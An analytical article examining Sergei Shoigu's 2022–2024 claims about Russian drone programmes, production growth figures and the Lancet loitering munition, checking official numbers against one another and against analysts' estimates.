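# Sergei Shoigu on drones and AI-enabled weapons during the war in Ukraine, 2022–2024

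## The promise of large drones in 2022 and the shortage of small ones

Sergei Shoigu was Russia's defence minister from November 2012 to May 2024, when President Vladimir Putin made him secretary of the Security Council and gave the ministry to Andrei Belousov. In his last two years as minister, during the full-scale war in Ukraine, Shoigu repeatedly claimed in public that large drones would soon arrive, that factories were making many times more drones than before, and that drones using artificial intelligence would reach the front.

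Russia's defence minister buys weapons from factories that belong mostly to the state corporation Rostec or to private firms. His ministry decides what the forces need, tests prototypes and signs contracts under the state defence order, the government's plan for buying and repairing weapons. The minister also leads the Defence Ministry board, a council of senior officers and officials, and answers to the president.

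A drone is an unmanned aircraft flown by a remote operator or its own software. Reconnaissance drones such as the Orlan-10 carry cameras and find targets for artillery. Heavy strike drones weigh a tonne or more, drop bombs or fire missiles, and return to base. A loitering munition such as the Lancet has a built-in warhead, circles until its operator picks a target, and then dives into it. An FPV ("first-person view") drone is small and cheap, and its pilot steers it using live video from its camera, often straight into the target.

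The defence analyst Pavel Luzin (2023) estimated in *Russian Military Drones* that Russian industry had supplied the forces with more than 2,000 reconnaissance drones by 2022, possibly close to 3,000. Very few Russian drones were armed. The main combat models were still in development, and the first loitering munitions had only just finished their trials.

### "Strategic" drones in the near future

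On 20 May 2022, twelve weeks into the war, Shoigu told the board that the forces could expect "strategic" drones "in the near future". According to *Russian army to have strategic drones soon*, an account of the meeting by the state news agency TASS, he said these aircraft would take pressure off aircrews, make reconnaissance and strike missions considerably cheaper, use less ammunition and reduce wear on manned planes.

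He added that advanced tactical drones kept arriving, and that drones had flown more than 25,000 hours since the invasion began. That sounds like a lot. Over 85 days it comes to about 290 hours a day, or some twelve drones in the air at any one moment across the whole of Ukraine. (The figure presumably leaves out the shop-bought quadcopters that volunteers were already sending to the troops.)

Shoigu did not define "strategic" and, in TASS's account, named no model. The board's agenda for the meeting included a draft programme to arm the Aerospace Forces and the Navy with medium- and long-range drones by 2030, and two aircraft then in development fit that description. Sukhoi's S-70 Okhotnik ("Hunter") is a jet-powered flying wing of more than 20 tonnes, with a shape meant to hide it from radar. The Altius is a seven-tonne propeller aircraft with a wingspan of 28.5 metres and a stated endurance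 of up to 48 hours. The Altius arguably fits the term "strategic" better, but officials were talking about the Okhotnik that week. Two days before Shoigu spoke, Rostec (2022) announced that its head, Sergei Chemezov, had told Putin that serial production and deliveries of the Okhotnik would begin in 2023.

The Okhotnik's schedule had already begun to shift. In April 2021 Andrei Yelchaninov of the Military-Industrial Commission, a government body for the arms industry, promised the first production-standard aircraft by 2024, according to Shephard Media's *Russia looks ahead to 2024 for Okhotnik rollout*. That August, while visiting the Novosibirsk plant that builds the drone, Shoigu said he hoped that the work would be complete by 2022 and that the ministry could then sign a large long-term contract, according to TASS's *Russia’s defense chief expects work on latest strike drone to be completed*.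 His May 2022 promise was therefore at least his second, and little time remained to meet the first. In June 2022 Shephard Media's *Checkmate and Okhotnik face trouble despite positive spin from Rostec* warned that the invasion itself might delay the programme.

The Okhotnik's production date slipped again. In April 2023 Russian media expected production to start in two years, according to *Russia is to mass produce drones of all types* (Pohorilov, 2024). In January 2024 Shoigu pledged mass production of drones of every size, up to heavy strike aircraft. About two weeks later, on 25 January, a vice-governor of the Novosibirsk region said that state trials would end soon and that production should start in the second half of the year. Forecast International, which reported his remarks in *Russian Stealth Combat Drone Nearing Production* (2024), judged that Russia lagged behind its peers in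 combat drones. When Shoigu left the ministry that May, two years after his promise, the Okhotnik was still a prototype undergoing trials.

The Okhotnik had not got much further by 2026. On 5 October 2024 one lost contact with its controllers during a test flight and crossed the front line, and a Russian Su-57 fighter shot it down near Kostiantynivka. Ukraine recovered the wreckage. Großwald's *Russia's S-70 Okhotnik* treats the loss as proof of an immature programme, which seems fair, since Russia had to destroy its own aircraft. Accounts of what remains differ, though both imply that Russian forces have no fleet of Okhotniks. The National Interest's *Russia's New S-70 Okhotnik Stealth Drone Might Actually Happen* reports that Vladimir Artyakov, Rostec's deputy head, has spoken of "preliminary testing", several prototypes flying and a pilot batch in preparation. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s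 $15 million stealth drone is back* gives a Ukrainian count of about four prototypes built, with only one able to fly in early 2026.

The Altius has fared no better. Development began in 2011, and the ministry took the project away from its first design bureau in 2018, the year police arrested the bureau's head. A first supply contract followed in 2021. Militarnyi's *Russian Altius Drone Crashes due to Unknown Electronic Warfare Measures* (2025) reports that an Altius on a test flight crashed into a house near Kazan in July 2025. According to the manufacturer, an unidentified jammer had cut its communications and satellite navigation. The ministry may have accepted a few airframes, but a test flight fourteen years after development began suggests that the Altius was not yet in regular service.

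A more generous assessment of Shoigu would count the Orion, a smaller combat drone that did enter production in 2022. In January of that year he had inspected the drone's new factory at Dubna, near Moscow. The factory was meant to build 45 Orions a year by 2024, but Luzin put the actual rate in 2023 at under ten.

### Why the industry could not deliver

Luzin thought engines and machine tools mattered more for Russian drones than the imported microchips that commentators usually emphasize. The Orion flies on an Austrian piston engine, the Rotax 914. The Russian substitute was still in development, needed fifty foreign parts, and weighed 96 kilograms, compared with 74.7 for the Rotax. Until 2021, designers had planned to use a German diesel engine in the Altius. The Russian turboprop meant to replace it was due for certification only at the end of 2024, and even after that Luzin expected no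 more than two Altiuses a year. The Okhotnik uses fighter jet engines, which last 1,500 to 4,000 hours, compared with about 8,000 for an airliner engine of similar thrust. Luzin therefore doubted that the aircraft could fill a long-endurance role even if the ministry accepted it.

The machine tools came from Germany, Japan, the United States and a few other countries that now refused to sell them, and Luzin did not believe that China, Iran or North Korea could match their quality. Some of the weakness came from Russia's own decisions. After the 2008 war in Georgia exposed the army's poor reconnaissance, the government tried to develop every type of drone at once, from small electric reconnaissance models to heavy jet-powered ones, and spread its money and engineers thinly. State corporations, regional elites and universities then competed for the funds. In Luzin's view, the programme became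 partly a way to give money to the arms sector, which made it politically hard to cut back.

### What the front lacked

None of these aircraft would have helped a platoon see behind the next line of trees, which takes a drone small enough to carry in a rucksack and cheap enough to lose. The army had built its drone units at brigade and division level, and Luzin describes a "deficit of small drones on the tactical level" that became critical once the war began. Smaller units came to depend on Chinese quadcopters, mainly from DJI, that businessmen, volunteers and regional administrations bought for them. These filled part of the gap, but Luzin thought they did nothing to weaken Ukraine's lead.

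The army was meanwhile losing its reconnaissance drones. By 13 September 2023 the open-source group Oryx had confirmed 300 losses from photographs and video, 183 of them Orlan-10s and their variants. This is a minimum, because many drones come down where nobody films them. Ukraine's general staff claimed 4,650, but that total includes hundreds of expendable Iranian drones and comes from one side in the war.

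To fill the gap at long range, Russia began launching Iranian Shahed drones in large numbers in autumn 2022, chiefly the Shahed-136, which it calls the Geran-2. The Shahed-136 weighs 200 kilograms and has a piston engine and a warhead of about 50 kilograms. Luzin classes it as a loitering munition, although the basic version flies to coordinates that its crew enters before launch. It made up for a shortage of cruise missiles. In 2023 Russia opened its own assembly plant at Yelabuga in Tatarstan. *A Closer Look at the Yelabuga UAV Factory* (Bermudez, Cha and Jun, 2026) describes the plant as a major production site that China reportedly supports with components and machine tools.

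The Shahed did much of what Shoigu had promised the strategic drones would do. It struck distant targets cheaply and without risk to a crew. Euromaidan Press prices an Okhotnik at about $15 million, while published estimates for a Russian-built Geran-2 run from roughly $10,000 to $80,000. Even at the top estimate, the price of one Okhotnik would buy nearly 190 Gerans. A Geran flies only once and carries far less, so the price comparison overstates its advantage. Shoigu's economic case for unmanned strikes was still sound, but it applied to the Shahed rather than to the strategic drones he had made it for.

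Drone production at Yelabuga, in Tatarstan, also gives reason to doubt part of Luzin's forecast. He correctly expected Russia to rely increasingly on consumer drones and simple expendable ones. But he also expected its capacity for precise long-range strikes to stagnate or shrink, and doubted that the plant could get engines and parts. By late spring 2025, estimates of Geran-2 output had reached about 170 a day. The bottlenecks he identified held back large, complicated aircraft but did much less to limit production of a simple drone like the Geran-2, especially with Chinese help.

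### Joining drones to guns

Shoigu spoke about drones again on 30 November 2022, after months of retreats. In remarks to the board about missile forces and artillery, he said the army was testing new methods, first of all "reconnaissance and assault systems" that combine drones with existing and future weapons, according to Interfax's *Russia to increase financing of govt defense contracts 1.5 times in 2023* (2022). These are usually called reconnaissance-strike systems in English. He also called for new weapons at the front but did not specify which, as The Moscow Times' *Russian Defense Chief Calls for ‘Next-Gen’ Weapons Use in Ukraine* (2022) pointed out.

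Such a system is a chain of people and machines. Suppose the crew of an Orlan-10 spots a howitzer. The crew works out the gun's coordinates from the drone's position and camera angle, then sends them to a command post. An officer there decides whether the target is worth a strike and which weapon can reach it: a gun battery, a rocket launcher, an aircraft or a loitering munition. If the officer chooses a battery, its crew converts the coordinates into a bearing, an elevation and a charge, and fires. The drone stays overhead so its operator can watch where the shells land and send corrections. The battery fires again, and the camera shows whether the howitzer is out of action.

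The time between the first sighting and the first accurate shell decides the outcome. If a howitzer crew can fire and drive away in five minutes, a strike that takes twenty minutes to arrange will hit an empty field, however good the drone's camera is.

*Russian Unmanned Systems*, from the Kyiv think tank Ukrainian Prism, notes that drones had already helped make Russian artillery effective in eastern Ukraine in 2014–2015. The difficulty was scale. In Syria, Luzin writes, Russia never had more than 70 drones deployed at a time, and the methods it used there did not suit a front the size of Ukraine's. Drone and artillery units often could not communicate properly, and too many decisions had to go up to a senior headquarters and back. Ukraine passed information from drone to gun much faster, partly because its army had been adopting software and working methods from private companies since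 2014. More drones alone would not have closed that gap, so Shoigu was right to speak of systems.

Three weeks later, at the board's enlarged meeting on 21 December 2022, Putin went further and said that drones must be available to battalions, companies, platoons and even sections, which have about ten soldiers each. He wanted the drones in a single reconnaissance network, with secure channels to headquarters and target data passed on in real time, according to TASS's *Putin highlights need to integrate combat drones into single network*. He said that each soldier should soon be able to receive what a drone sees, and that this was technically possible "practically now". He also spoke of drones with elements of artificial intelligence. Shoigu had expected strategic drones in the near future, but Putin listed them among the things that still needed improving.

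Shoigu told the same meeting that 250,000 troops had taken part in the war so far, which allows a rough estimate of how many drones he was asking for. If a third of those troops served in platoons of thirty, there were about 2,800 platoons, and giving each one drone would have used up the entire pre-war stock, most of which was the wrong kind. Luzin's estimates for nine Russian manufacturers in 2023 add up to fewer than 1,000 drones a year.

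### How much Shoigu admitted

Putin's demand that platoons have drones amounts to an admission that not all of them did. Shoigu was more guarded. In May he had said that tactical drones kept arriving, and in November he named drones among the keys to defeating the enemy but did not say that the army was short of them.

Shoigu came closest to admitting the shortage of small drones at the December meeting, where he conceded that the fighting had revealed problems in communications, automated command systems and counter-battery warfare (finding and destroying enemy guns). *Russia announces expansion of military capabilities. 302nd day of the war* (Ber, 2022) summarises his remarks without mentioning drones. All three problems, however, affect the chain from drone to gun. Shoigu admitted that this chain worked badly but did not acknowledge that it lacked drones. He was more open about procurement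 in general. In November he had promised that contractors would fulfil at least 99 per cent of the state defence order, but Ber reports a figure of 91 per cent for 2022.

Russian officials spoke more bluntly years later. In December 2025 they acknowledged that Russia trailed Ukraine in heavy multicopters, the large rotor drones that drop bombs and carry supplies near the front, according to United24 Media's *Russia admits it's falling behind Ukraine in heavy combat drones*. In March 2026 Shoigu, by then at the Security Council, said Ukraine's drones had advanced so far that "no Russian region can feel safe", The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian drones pose threat to Russia's Ural region* reported.

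## How many drones: the claims of sixteenfold and seventeenfold growth

In late 2023 Shoigu began to report growth in the supply of drones, after mostly making promises until then. Over three months he gave three similar figures, but each measured something different.

On 21 November 2023, Shoigu told the Defence Ministry board that drone deliveries to the troops had risen 16 times "compared to the beginning of last year", according to TASS's *Missile/artillery armament deliveries to Russian troops rise almost fivefold* (2023). On 19 December, he told the board's enlarged meeting that industry's drone output had risen 16.8 times, according to Interfax's *Shoigu*. On 20 February 2024, he told the editor-in-chief of TASS that the number of drones had grown 17-fold. TASS (2024) took this to mean drones in use by the army, as did Roshchina (2024), who quoted him in *Russian Defence Minister boasts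 significant increase in tank and UAV production* as saying that the troops now had 17 times more.

Deliveries can include Iranian Shaheds and Chinese quadcopters, which are not Russian output. Output includes drones still in warehouses. The number in service depends on losses, and an army that flies most of its FPV drones into targets within weeks has far fewer on hand than it receives in a year. Separate measurements of growth in all three would probably have differed by more than 16, 16.8 and 17 do.

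The February figure looks like a rounded and reworded version of the December one. In December Shoigu said tank output was up 5.6 times and artillery round output 17.5 times. In February he said "almost six-fold" for tanks and again 17.5 for shells. The tank figure makes no sense as a statement about the army's stock. The Ground Forces received 1,530 new and upgraded tanks in 2023. Two years of deliveries at that rate, without a single loss, could sextuple only a fleet of about 600, and Russia invaded Ukraine with far more tanks than that.

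### No count for drones

A growth multiple alone does not show how many drones were produced. Output grows 16.8 times whether it rises from 10 drones a month to 168 or from 10,000 to 168,000.

Shoigu gave quantities for other weapons. Besides the tanks, his December report listed 2,518 infantry fighting vehicles and armoured personnel carriers, 237 planes and helicopters, 86 anti-aircraft weapons and 67 radar stations, according to TASS's *Russian Ground Forces receive 1,500 new, upgraded tanks in 2023* (2023). Neither account of the speech has a number for drones. At a ceremony for the year's arms deliveries on 26 January, he again gave no figure in the remarks quoted by the Russian Defence Ministry (2024), saying that production of the weapons in demand had increased "many times over".

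*Объём поставок БПЛА в российские войска с 2022 года увеличился в десятки раз* (www1.ru, 2025) reports that in June 2025 Viktor Yevtukhov, who runs the Kremlin directorate for the defence industry, declined to give drone totals, saying they were classified. Putin had already announced two of those totals publicly.

Officials did not agree on the multiples either. On 5 December 2023, between Shoigu's first figure and his second, Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin said that drone production over eleven months had doubled on the previous year, TASS reported. The figures for tanks are also inconsistent. In 2023 Shoigu's multiple for tank output was 5.6. A year later his successor, Belousov, said that tank deliveries were seven times those of 2022. In December 2025 Putin put the growth in armoured vehicles since 2022 at 2.2 times, with light armour listed separately, according to TASS's *Putin notes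 multiple growth in production of weapons in demand* (2025). It seems much more likely that these officials were counting different vehicles against different starting points than that tank production fell by more than half in 2025. Hird, Stepanenko and colleagues (2023) report in *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 19, 2023*, written for the Institute for the Study of War in Washington, that Russian officials similarly change troop totals by including or leaving out whole categories of personnel.

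### Putin's totals

Putin gave the first absolute figure on 19 September 2024, four months after Shoigu had left the ministry. He said that the armed forces had received about 140,000 drones of various types in 2023 and that production was due to rise almost tenfold in 2024, according to Romanenko (2024), in *Putin announces plans to increase Russian drone production in 2024*. The 2023 figure is an average of 384 drones a day, or about one a day for every two and a half kilometres of a front roughly 1,000 kilometres long.

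A full tenfold rise would mean 1.4 million drones in 2024, or about 3,800 a day. Other official statements fit this well. On 30 July 2024 Belousov said that Russia was making nearly 4,000 FPV drones a day, as Savage (2024), in *Ukraine conflict*, reported for the defence publisher Janes. In April 2025 Putin gave the result for 2024 as more than 1.5 million drones, including about 4,000 FPV drones sent to the front daily. That many FPV drones every day for a year make 1.46 million, so by number they account for almost everything Russia delivered. (The agreement between these figures shows that officials were consistent with one another. It does not show that anyone outside the government had counted.)

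The totals for 2023 and 2024 can be used to calculate the 2022 figure that each official multiple implies. Belousov gave another multiple at the enlarged board meeting of December 2024, saying that drone deliveries in 2024 were 23 times those of 2022. *Russlands militärpolitisches Fazit 2024 zur Erweiterten Kollegiumssitzung des Verteidigungsministeriums* (Böhme, 2025) gives the speech in German translation.

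| Official claim | Calculation | Implied total for 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Shoigu, December 2023: output up 16.8 times | 140,000 ÷ 16.8 | about 8,300 |
| Mishustin, December 2023: output doubled | 140,000 ÷ 2 | about 70,000 |
| Belousov, December 2024: deliveries 23 times those of 2022 | 1,500,000 ÷ 23 | about 65,000 |

Shoigu's figure is the odd one out. If deliveries had grown 16.8 times from 2022 to 2023 and then 10.7 times from 2023 to 2024, the rise over the two years would have been about 180 times, and Belousov said 23. (Yevtukhov's version does not settle the matter. The Russian headline has growth by tens of times, which is compatible with 23. The English text under it has "tenfold", which would put 2022 above 2023.)

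Shoigu may have been comparing monthly rates while the others compared annual totals. His November wording, which uses the beginning of 2022 as the baseline, suggests this. For example, a factory might make 100 drones in January 2022, increase output steadily to 1,000 a month by the end of that year, and reach 1,600 a month late in 2023. Its monthly output would have grown sixteenfold, but its total for 2023 would be only a little more than double the total for 2022. In such a case, Shoigu's and Mishustin's claims could both be true.

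This does not fully explain Shoigu's multiple, which must also be consistent with Putin's total. By November 2023 the army was presumably receiving at least the year's average of 384 drones a day. Sixteenfold growth would then mean that it was receiving at least 24 a day, or about 720 a month, at the beginning of 2022. It cannot have been receiving that many every month before the invasion, because 720 is a quarter to a third of Luzin's whole pre-war total of 2,000 to 3,000.

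So the 16.8-fold and 140,000 figures probably cover different sets of drones. Shoigu may have been counting the military models that his ministry ordered from established factories, and few or none of the cheap FPV drones that make up most of Putin's totals. In that case, the total number of drones grew much more than he claimed. If the army had been receiving about 1,000 drones a year before the war, 140,000 would be a 140-fold increase.

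The higher totals for 2022 are also hard to believe. About 65,000 drones would have been more than twenty for each of the perhaps 2,800 platoons then at the front, yet at the end of that year Putin was still demanding that platoons have drones. The higher totals could be partly explained by the short life of small drones and by Belousov possibly counting quadcopters bought abroad. Even so, 8,300 is easier to believe as a total for 2022, though no one has published a figure that would settle the question.

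### "Thousands a day"

Shoigu did once come close to an absolute figure. In the February 2024 interview he spoke of a "giant leap" in unmanned aviation over the previous eight or nine months. Russian forces, he said, were using "hundreds of FPV drones a day", and production amounted to "thousands a day", TASS reported. (Artificial intelligence, he added, would come next.)

"Thousands" of drones a day has to mean at least 2,000 a day, or 730,000 a year. That is more than five times the number the army received in 2023.

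The 2023 average of 384 a day is a slightly unfair basis for comparison, because output was rising and would have been well above that by New Year. A better test is to assume that deliveries grew by the same percentage every month and that the 2024 total was 10.7 times the 2023 total. The daily rate then also grows 10.7-fold in a year. For 2023 deliveries to total 140,000, the rate has to rise from about 94 a day at the start of that year to about 1,000 at the end. It reaches roughly 1,400 on the day of Shoigu's interview and passes 2,000 in mid-April, which would make his claim a couple of months premature.

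The same curve gives about 3,900 drones a day at the end of July, almost exactly what Belousov claimed. But it passes 10,000 a day by December, and no official claimed anything close to that. Putin said in December that several thousand drones a day were reaching the troops, so growth must have levelled off. If it levelled off at about 4,000 a day, the year's total could reach 1.5 million only if deliveries were already close to 4,000 a day in the first months. Shoigu was therefore about right, judged by the total for 2024.

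Both of Putin's totals can be correct only if output rose very steeply around the turn of the year, or if the second total includes drones not counted in the first. "Thousands a day" is therefore possible, but only under one of these assumptions.

The gap between the number of drones made and the number used is also puzzling. If Russia was making 2,000 a day and using 500, its stocks were growing by 45,000 a month, less whatever went to training or failed before launch. An army short of FPV drones uses them about as fast as they arrive, and by December 2024 Belousov put daily use at more than 3,500, close to the rate of supply. Either a great many drones were still on their way to the front in February 2024, or Shoigu's production figure was higher than the number the army was receiving.

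Shoigu gave no multiple that compared Russia's drone output with Ukraine's. On 20 December 2023, the day after his speech, Oleksandr Kamyshin, Ukraine's minister for strategic industries, said that his country would make more than 50,000 FPV drones that month, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine produced over 50,000 FPV drones in December* (2023). That is about 1,600 FPV drones a day. The figure is an official's boast, and comparing it with Russia's yearly average sets one good month against a whole year. But even the 1,000 drones of all types that Russia might have been making each day by then would have been fewer.

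### The target for 2024

In a conference call with senior commanders on 9 January 2024, Shoigu promised serial production of drones "from ultra-small drones to heavy attack ones", according to TASS's *Russia to focus on provisioning of troops* (2024). Pohorilov reported that he also promised more supplies of the types most in demand. Shoigu gave no figures for either promise and no date more specific than the year.

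Putin had set the target. At the enlarged board meeting three weeks earlier, he had called for a family of drones, from heavy strike aircraft to ultra-small ones, and for more supplies of the most needed models, according to TASS's *Purchases of most-needed equipment for special operation up 7 times*. Shoigu repeated the range in reverse order and did not hide that it came from Putin. The next day, Alexander Tikhonov described Shoigu's speech in the army newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda* as a more detailed version of tasks Putin had set in December.

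Savage traces the policy back another year, to an order Putin gave in December 2022 to scale up drone development. A list of 28 instructions followed, covering serial production of drones and components, the infrastructure for it, staff training and measures to raise demand for Russian models. In June 2023 Putin ordered a network of centres to support design, testing and production. Shoigu's ministry had to carry out much of this and deserves some credit for the results, but the policy he announced in January 2024 was more than a year old. The results were also uneven, since small drones multiplied while the Okhotnik remained a prototype.

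### Drones from outside the state order

Putin said the armed forces had "received" 140,000 drones, so it is unclear whether the figure includes drones that volunteers, businessmen and regional governments bought for the troops.

Hird and colleagues report that Bashkortostan, a republic in the Urals, set aside 4.6 billion roubles (about $50.8 million) for the war in its 2024 budget. Of this, 2.8 billion roubles was for supporting volunteers and mobilised men and for buying goods needed at the front, such as vehicles and anti-drone guns. In their view, Russia's regions appear to be paying for much of the federal government's war.

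Small private makers make it harder still to separate what Russia produced from what the Defence Ministry supplied. In December 2024 the ministry said that civilian manufacturers were making up to 40,000 drones a month, and that it had bought more than 100,000 from them and from small design bureaus, according to TASS's *Civilian manufacturers ramp up drone production to 40,000 units per month*. That peak rate is about 1,300 a day, roughly a third of the national figure for FPV drones. The ministry's purchases equal only about two and a half months of such output, so either these firms had grown very recently or many of their drones were reaching the troops through other buyers. Belousov has credited the "civilian defense industrial complex" with 31 types of drone, TASS reports. If Shoigu's "thousands a day" included drones from workshops like these, it could have been accurate for Russian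 production but still have overstated what his ministry was supplying.

### Whether the front had enough

Outside criticism of supply under Shoigu mostly concerned equipment in general. In January 2023, Russian nationalists were asking why commanders had sent soldiers into battle without the right equipment, intelligence or even medical kits, according to TIGPost's *Russia pledges stronger military as Ukraine war drags on*. Shoigu listed better drones among his tasks that month. The nationalists' complaints predate the growth he later claimed, so they cannot refute it. Hird and colleagues' assessment of his December 2023 speech is closer in time. He had described two newly formed armies as fully equipped, and they thought it "highly unlikely" that any of the new formations were.

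On 1 May 2024, less than two weeks before Putin moved him to another post, Shoigu told commanders that the volume and quality of weapons supplied to the troops had to increase to maintain the pace of the offensive, according to Yeni Safak's *Russian DefMin outlines need to increase military supplies to frontline* (2024). He was referring to weapons in general, not specifically to drones.

In December 2024 Putin conceded that some drone models had proved too expensive and too complicated to operate at the start of the war. On 23 April 2025, in the speech in which he announced the 1.5 million, he said of FPV drones, "We still lack them." Romanenko (2025), in *Putin admits shortage of FPV drones despite daily frontline deliveries*, quotes him as adding that troops at the front were very much waiting for them. Deliveries had by then reached 4,000 FPV drones a day, more than ten times the 2023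 average of 384 drones of all types a day. If 4,000 a day were too few, the 2023 supply had been far too small, despite the sixteenfold growth Shoigu claimed for that year.

Russia has since planned on a much larger scale. Ukranews' *Russia sharply increases drone production* (2026), citing Bloomberg, gives a target of 7.3 million FPV drones for 2026, or 20,000 a day.

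## The February 2024 factory inspection and the Lancet

On 10 February 2024, ten days before he told TASS that Russia was making "thousands" of drones a day, Shoigu toured drone factories in Udmurtia, a republic between the Volga and the Urals. The factories belong to the rifle maker Kalashnikov and its subsidiary ZALA Aero, which makes the Lancet. Shoigu had inspected drone plants before, at Novosibirsk in August 2021 and Dubna in January 2022, but those built the large drones that were mostly not delivered. The Udmurtia factories made drones that the army was already using in large numbers.

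The managers told Shoigu that new workshops opened since 2022 had made it possible to raise drone output by 60 per cent, and that output could eventually grow several times over, according to TASS's *Shoigu inspects drone production at Kalashnikov enterprises in Udmurtia*. Harward, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, February 10, 2024*, took this to mean that output had risen by 60 per cent since 2022. The ministry's wording is looser, since a new workshop can make growth possible before it happens. Neither account gives output as a number of drones.

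Staff also showed Shoigu new composite materials. According to www1.ru's *«Калашников» повысил живучесть беспилотников за счет применения композитных материалов* (2024), a Kalashnikov employee told him that nothing broke on landing any more. This helps reconnaissance drones, which are reused, but not loitering munitions, which are destroyed when they strike. At ZALA he saw new strike and reconnaissance models that designers had changed in light of the fighting.

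In ministry footage reported by Reuters (Light, 2024, *Russia's military drone production ramping up, says defence minister*), Shoigu made the fairly cautious claim that the capacity Russia had built allowed it to complete "most of the tasks" it faced. He added that problems with artificial intelligence and electronic warfare remained, and ordered the manufacturers to concentrate on signal relay, control, targeting and target designation. He also wanted Kalashnikov's Strela anti-aircraft missile at every important oil and gas site. Harward and colleagues point out that Ukrainian drones had recently hit several Russian refineries, so part of the factory tour concerned defence against drones.

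### How 60 per cent fits with 16.8 times

Kalashnikov's 60 per cent growth is far smaller than the 16.8-fold national growth that Shoigu had announced in December. Both figures can be true if most of the growth happened elsewhere.

If Kalashnikov had made all of Russia's drones in the starting period, say 100, a 60 per cent rise would take it to 160, while 16.8-fold growth would take the country to 1,680. Kalashnikov would then make less than a tenth of Russia's drones and account for 60 of the 1,580 extra ones, under 4 per cent. In reality it had competitors from the start, so its contribution was even smaller. If it made half the drones at the start, everyone else's output must have grown 32-fold.

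*From the Frontlines to the Future*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center by Jones, Syed and Hansen (2023), reports that Russia had ordered more than 1,500 new Lancets by October 2023. Even if ZALA had delivered all of them that year, they would have made up about 1 per cent of Putin's total of 140,000 drones for 2023. The rest of the increase must have come mainly from makers of small, cheap drones.

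This makes it harder to explain the 16.8 as a count of military models from established factories. Kalashnikov is one of those factories, and its multiple was 1.6. The other established makers would have needed enormous growth to bring the average up to 16.8.

Apparently on the same visit, ZALA's chief designer, Alexander Zakharov, told Shoigu that the company's output of high-precision weapons had risen fiftyfold since the start of the war, a much larger increase than the one claimed for Kalashnikov's drones. He did not say which weapons he meant or how many the company made. If they count towards Kalashnikov's drone total, both claims can be true only if these weapons made up about 3 per cent or less of the group's drones at the start of the war, because fifty times any larger share would exceed the new total. That is plausible for the Lancet, which had barely entered service when the invasion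 began.

Before Shoigu's visit, Putin had ordered factories to increase production of the Lancet and the Kub, an older loitering munition, according to Janes.

### The tenfold pledge

Kalashnikov's president, Alan Lushnikov, promised Shoigu that the group's subsidiary Izhevsk Unmanned Systems would increase its output tenfold in 2024, TASS reported five days after the visit. The subsidiary makes the Kub drone and the Tachyon and Granat reconnaissance drones. A new production shop of 5,800 square metres would make the increase possible, and the company had created 360 jobs.

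Kalashnikov repeated the target in July and said that output would grow several times more in 2025, with new designs making up over half of the plan, according to www1.ru's *«Ижевские беспилотные системы» в 2025 году увеличат выпуск перспективных БПЛА* (2024). Kalashnikov later described 2024 differently. In a statement about an early delivery of Kubs, which Asian Military Review published, it said that the company had increased its production *area* tenfold that year, which had allowed it to begin mass production.

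Floor space does not measure output. If the company had made ten times as many drones, it would probably have said so, and the change of wording suggests that it either missed the target or preferred not to discuss numbers. The early delivery shows that the plant was producing Kubs, but it is little evidence of growth without the size of the order.

The floor space also suggests that the company had been small. If the new shop accounts for the whole tenfold expansion, the old premises covered about 640 square metres, roughly one and a half basketball courts. Growing tenfold from that size is much easier than doing so from a large factory. Tenfold growth was also hardly more than Putin planned for the country as a whole that year.

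### How the Lancet works

The Lancet is an electric drone with X-shaped wings and a take-off weight of about 12 kilograms. *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike*, a study for the Royal United Services Institute in London (Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, 2026), reports that crews usually pair the Lancet with a reconnaissance drone, ZALA's Z-16, which can fly for four hours and has a range of more than 75 kilometres.

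The Z-16 goes up first and searches for a target such as a howitzer. Once its operator finds one, a crew launches the Lancet from a catapult. The Z-16 keeps the target in view and passes radio signals between the Lancet and its operator, who would otherwise lose contact when the Lancet flew behind hills or too far away. The operator watches video from the Lancet's camera, chooses where to hit and sends the Lancet into a dive at up to 300 kilometres an hour. The Z-16 films the impact, and if the Lancet misses, its operator can call for another.

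Some crews have sent Lancets out alone to look for targets, but flight time limits how long they can search. Early models could fly for 40 minutes at up to 110 kilometres an hour. At top speed, they needed 22 minutes to reach a target 40 kilometres away, the limit of their range, which left at most 18 minutes to look for it.

ZALA has since improved the drone's battery, antennas and communications. With relay drones, the newer model can fly 100 kilometres and sometimes further, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *A scalpel against air defences* (2026). Its warhead has grown from 3 kilograms to as much as 5, and comes in at least fifteen versions for different targets. In 2023 the American analyst Samuel Bendett, using Russian public sources, put the price at about 3 million roubles, or $35,000. That is many times the price of an FPV drone, but the Lancet flies much further and carries a camera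 good enough to find a gun under trees.

Many of the Lancet's components come from abroad. Faragasso, in *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts*, identified several key Western components, all commonly available commercially. On 16 March 2026 Ukrainian air defences shot down a Lancet over central Kyiv, far beyond the range of the 2022 model. Vlasiuk, Ukraine's sanctions envoy, reported in *Western-made parts keep ending up in Russian and Iranian weapons* that the wreckage contained around 50 foreign-made components from countries including the United States, Switzerland, Germany and Japan. Several were made after 2022, so they cannot all have come from old stockpiles.

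Hubina (2026) reported in *Ukrainian intelligence agency reveals inner components of Russian Lancet and Scalpel drones* that Ukrainian military intelligence then published 3D models of the Lancet and the Scalpel, a similar Russian loitering munition. The agency identified 62 foreign components across the two, according to UNN's *The GUR confirmed "Lancet" debris during a Russian attack*. They include a computing module from the American firm Nvidia that can run image-recognition software, aeronaut.media reports. Sanctions have evidently not cut off these parts, though they may have made them more expensive and slower to obtain. The production capacity that Shoigu said Russia had created referred to workshops and machine tools. The drones assembled with them still needed imported electronics.

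### What the filmed strikes show

Most statistics about the Lancet come from LostArmour, a pro-Russian website that has tracked losses in the fighting in Ukraine since 2015. It collects published strike videos and sorts them by target and result. By January 2025 it had recorded 2,806 uses and counted 77.7 per cent of them as hits, according to www1.ru's *Lancet kamikaze drones successfully hit targets in 77% of cases* (2025). Comparing these figures with LostArmour's tally from February 2024, the month of Shoigu's visit, shows how results changed afterwards.

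| LostArmour's count | To 28 February 2024 | To January 2025 | Added in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded uses | 1,163 | 2,806 | 1,643 |
| Target destroyed | 363 (31%) | 738 (26%) | 375 (23%) |
| Target damaged | 615 (53%) | 1,444 (51%) | 829 (50%) |
| Missed | 92 (8%) | 207 (7%) | 115 (7%) |
| Result unconfirmed | 91 (8%) | 417 (15%) | 326 (20%) |

(The misses for January 2025 are what remains after subtracting the other categories, and the first column falls two short of its total.)

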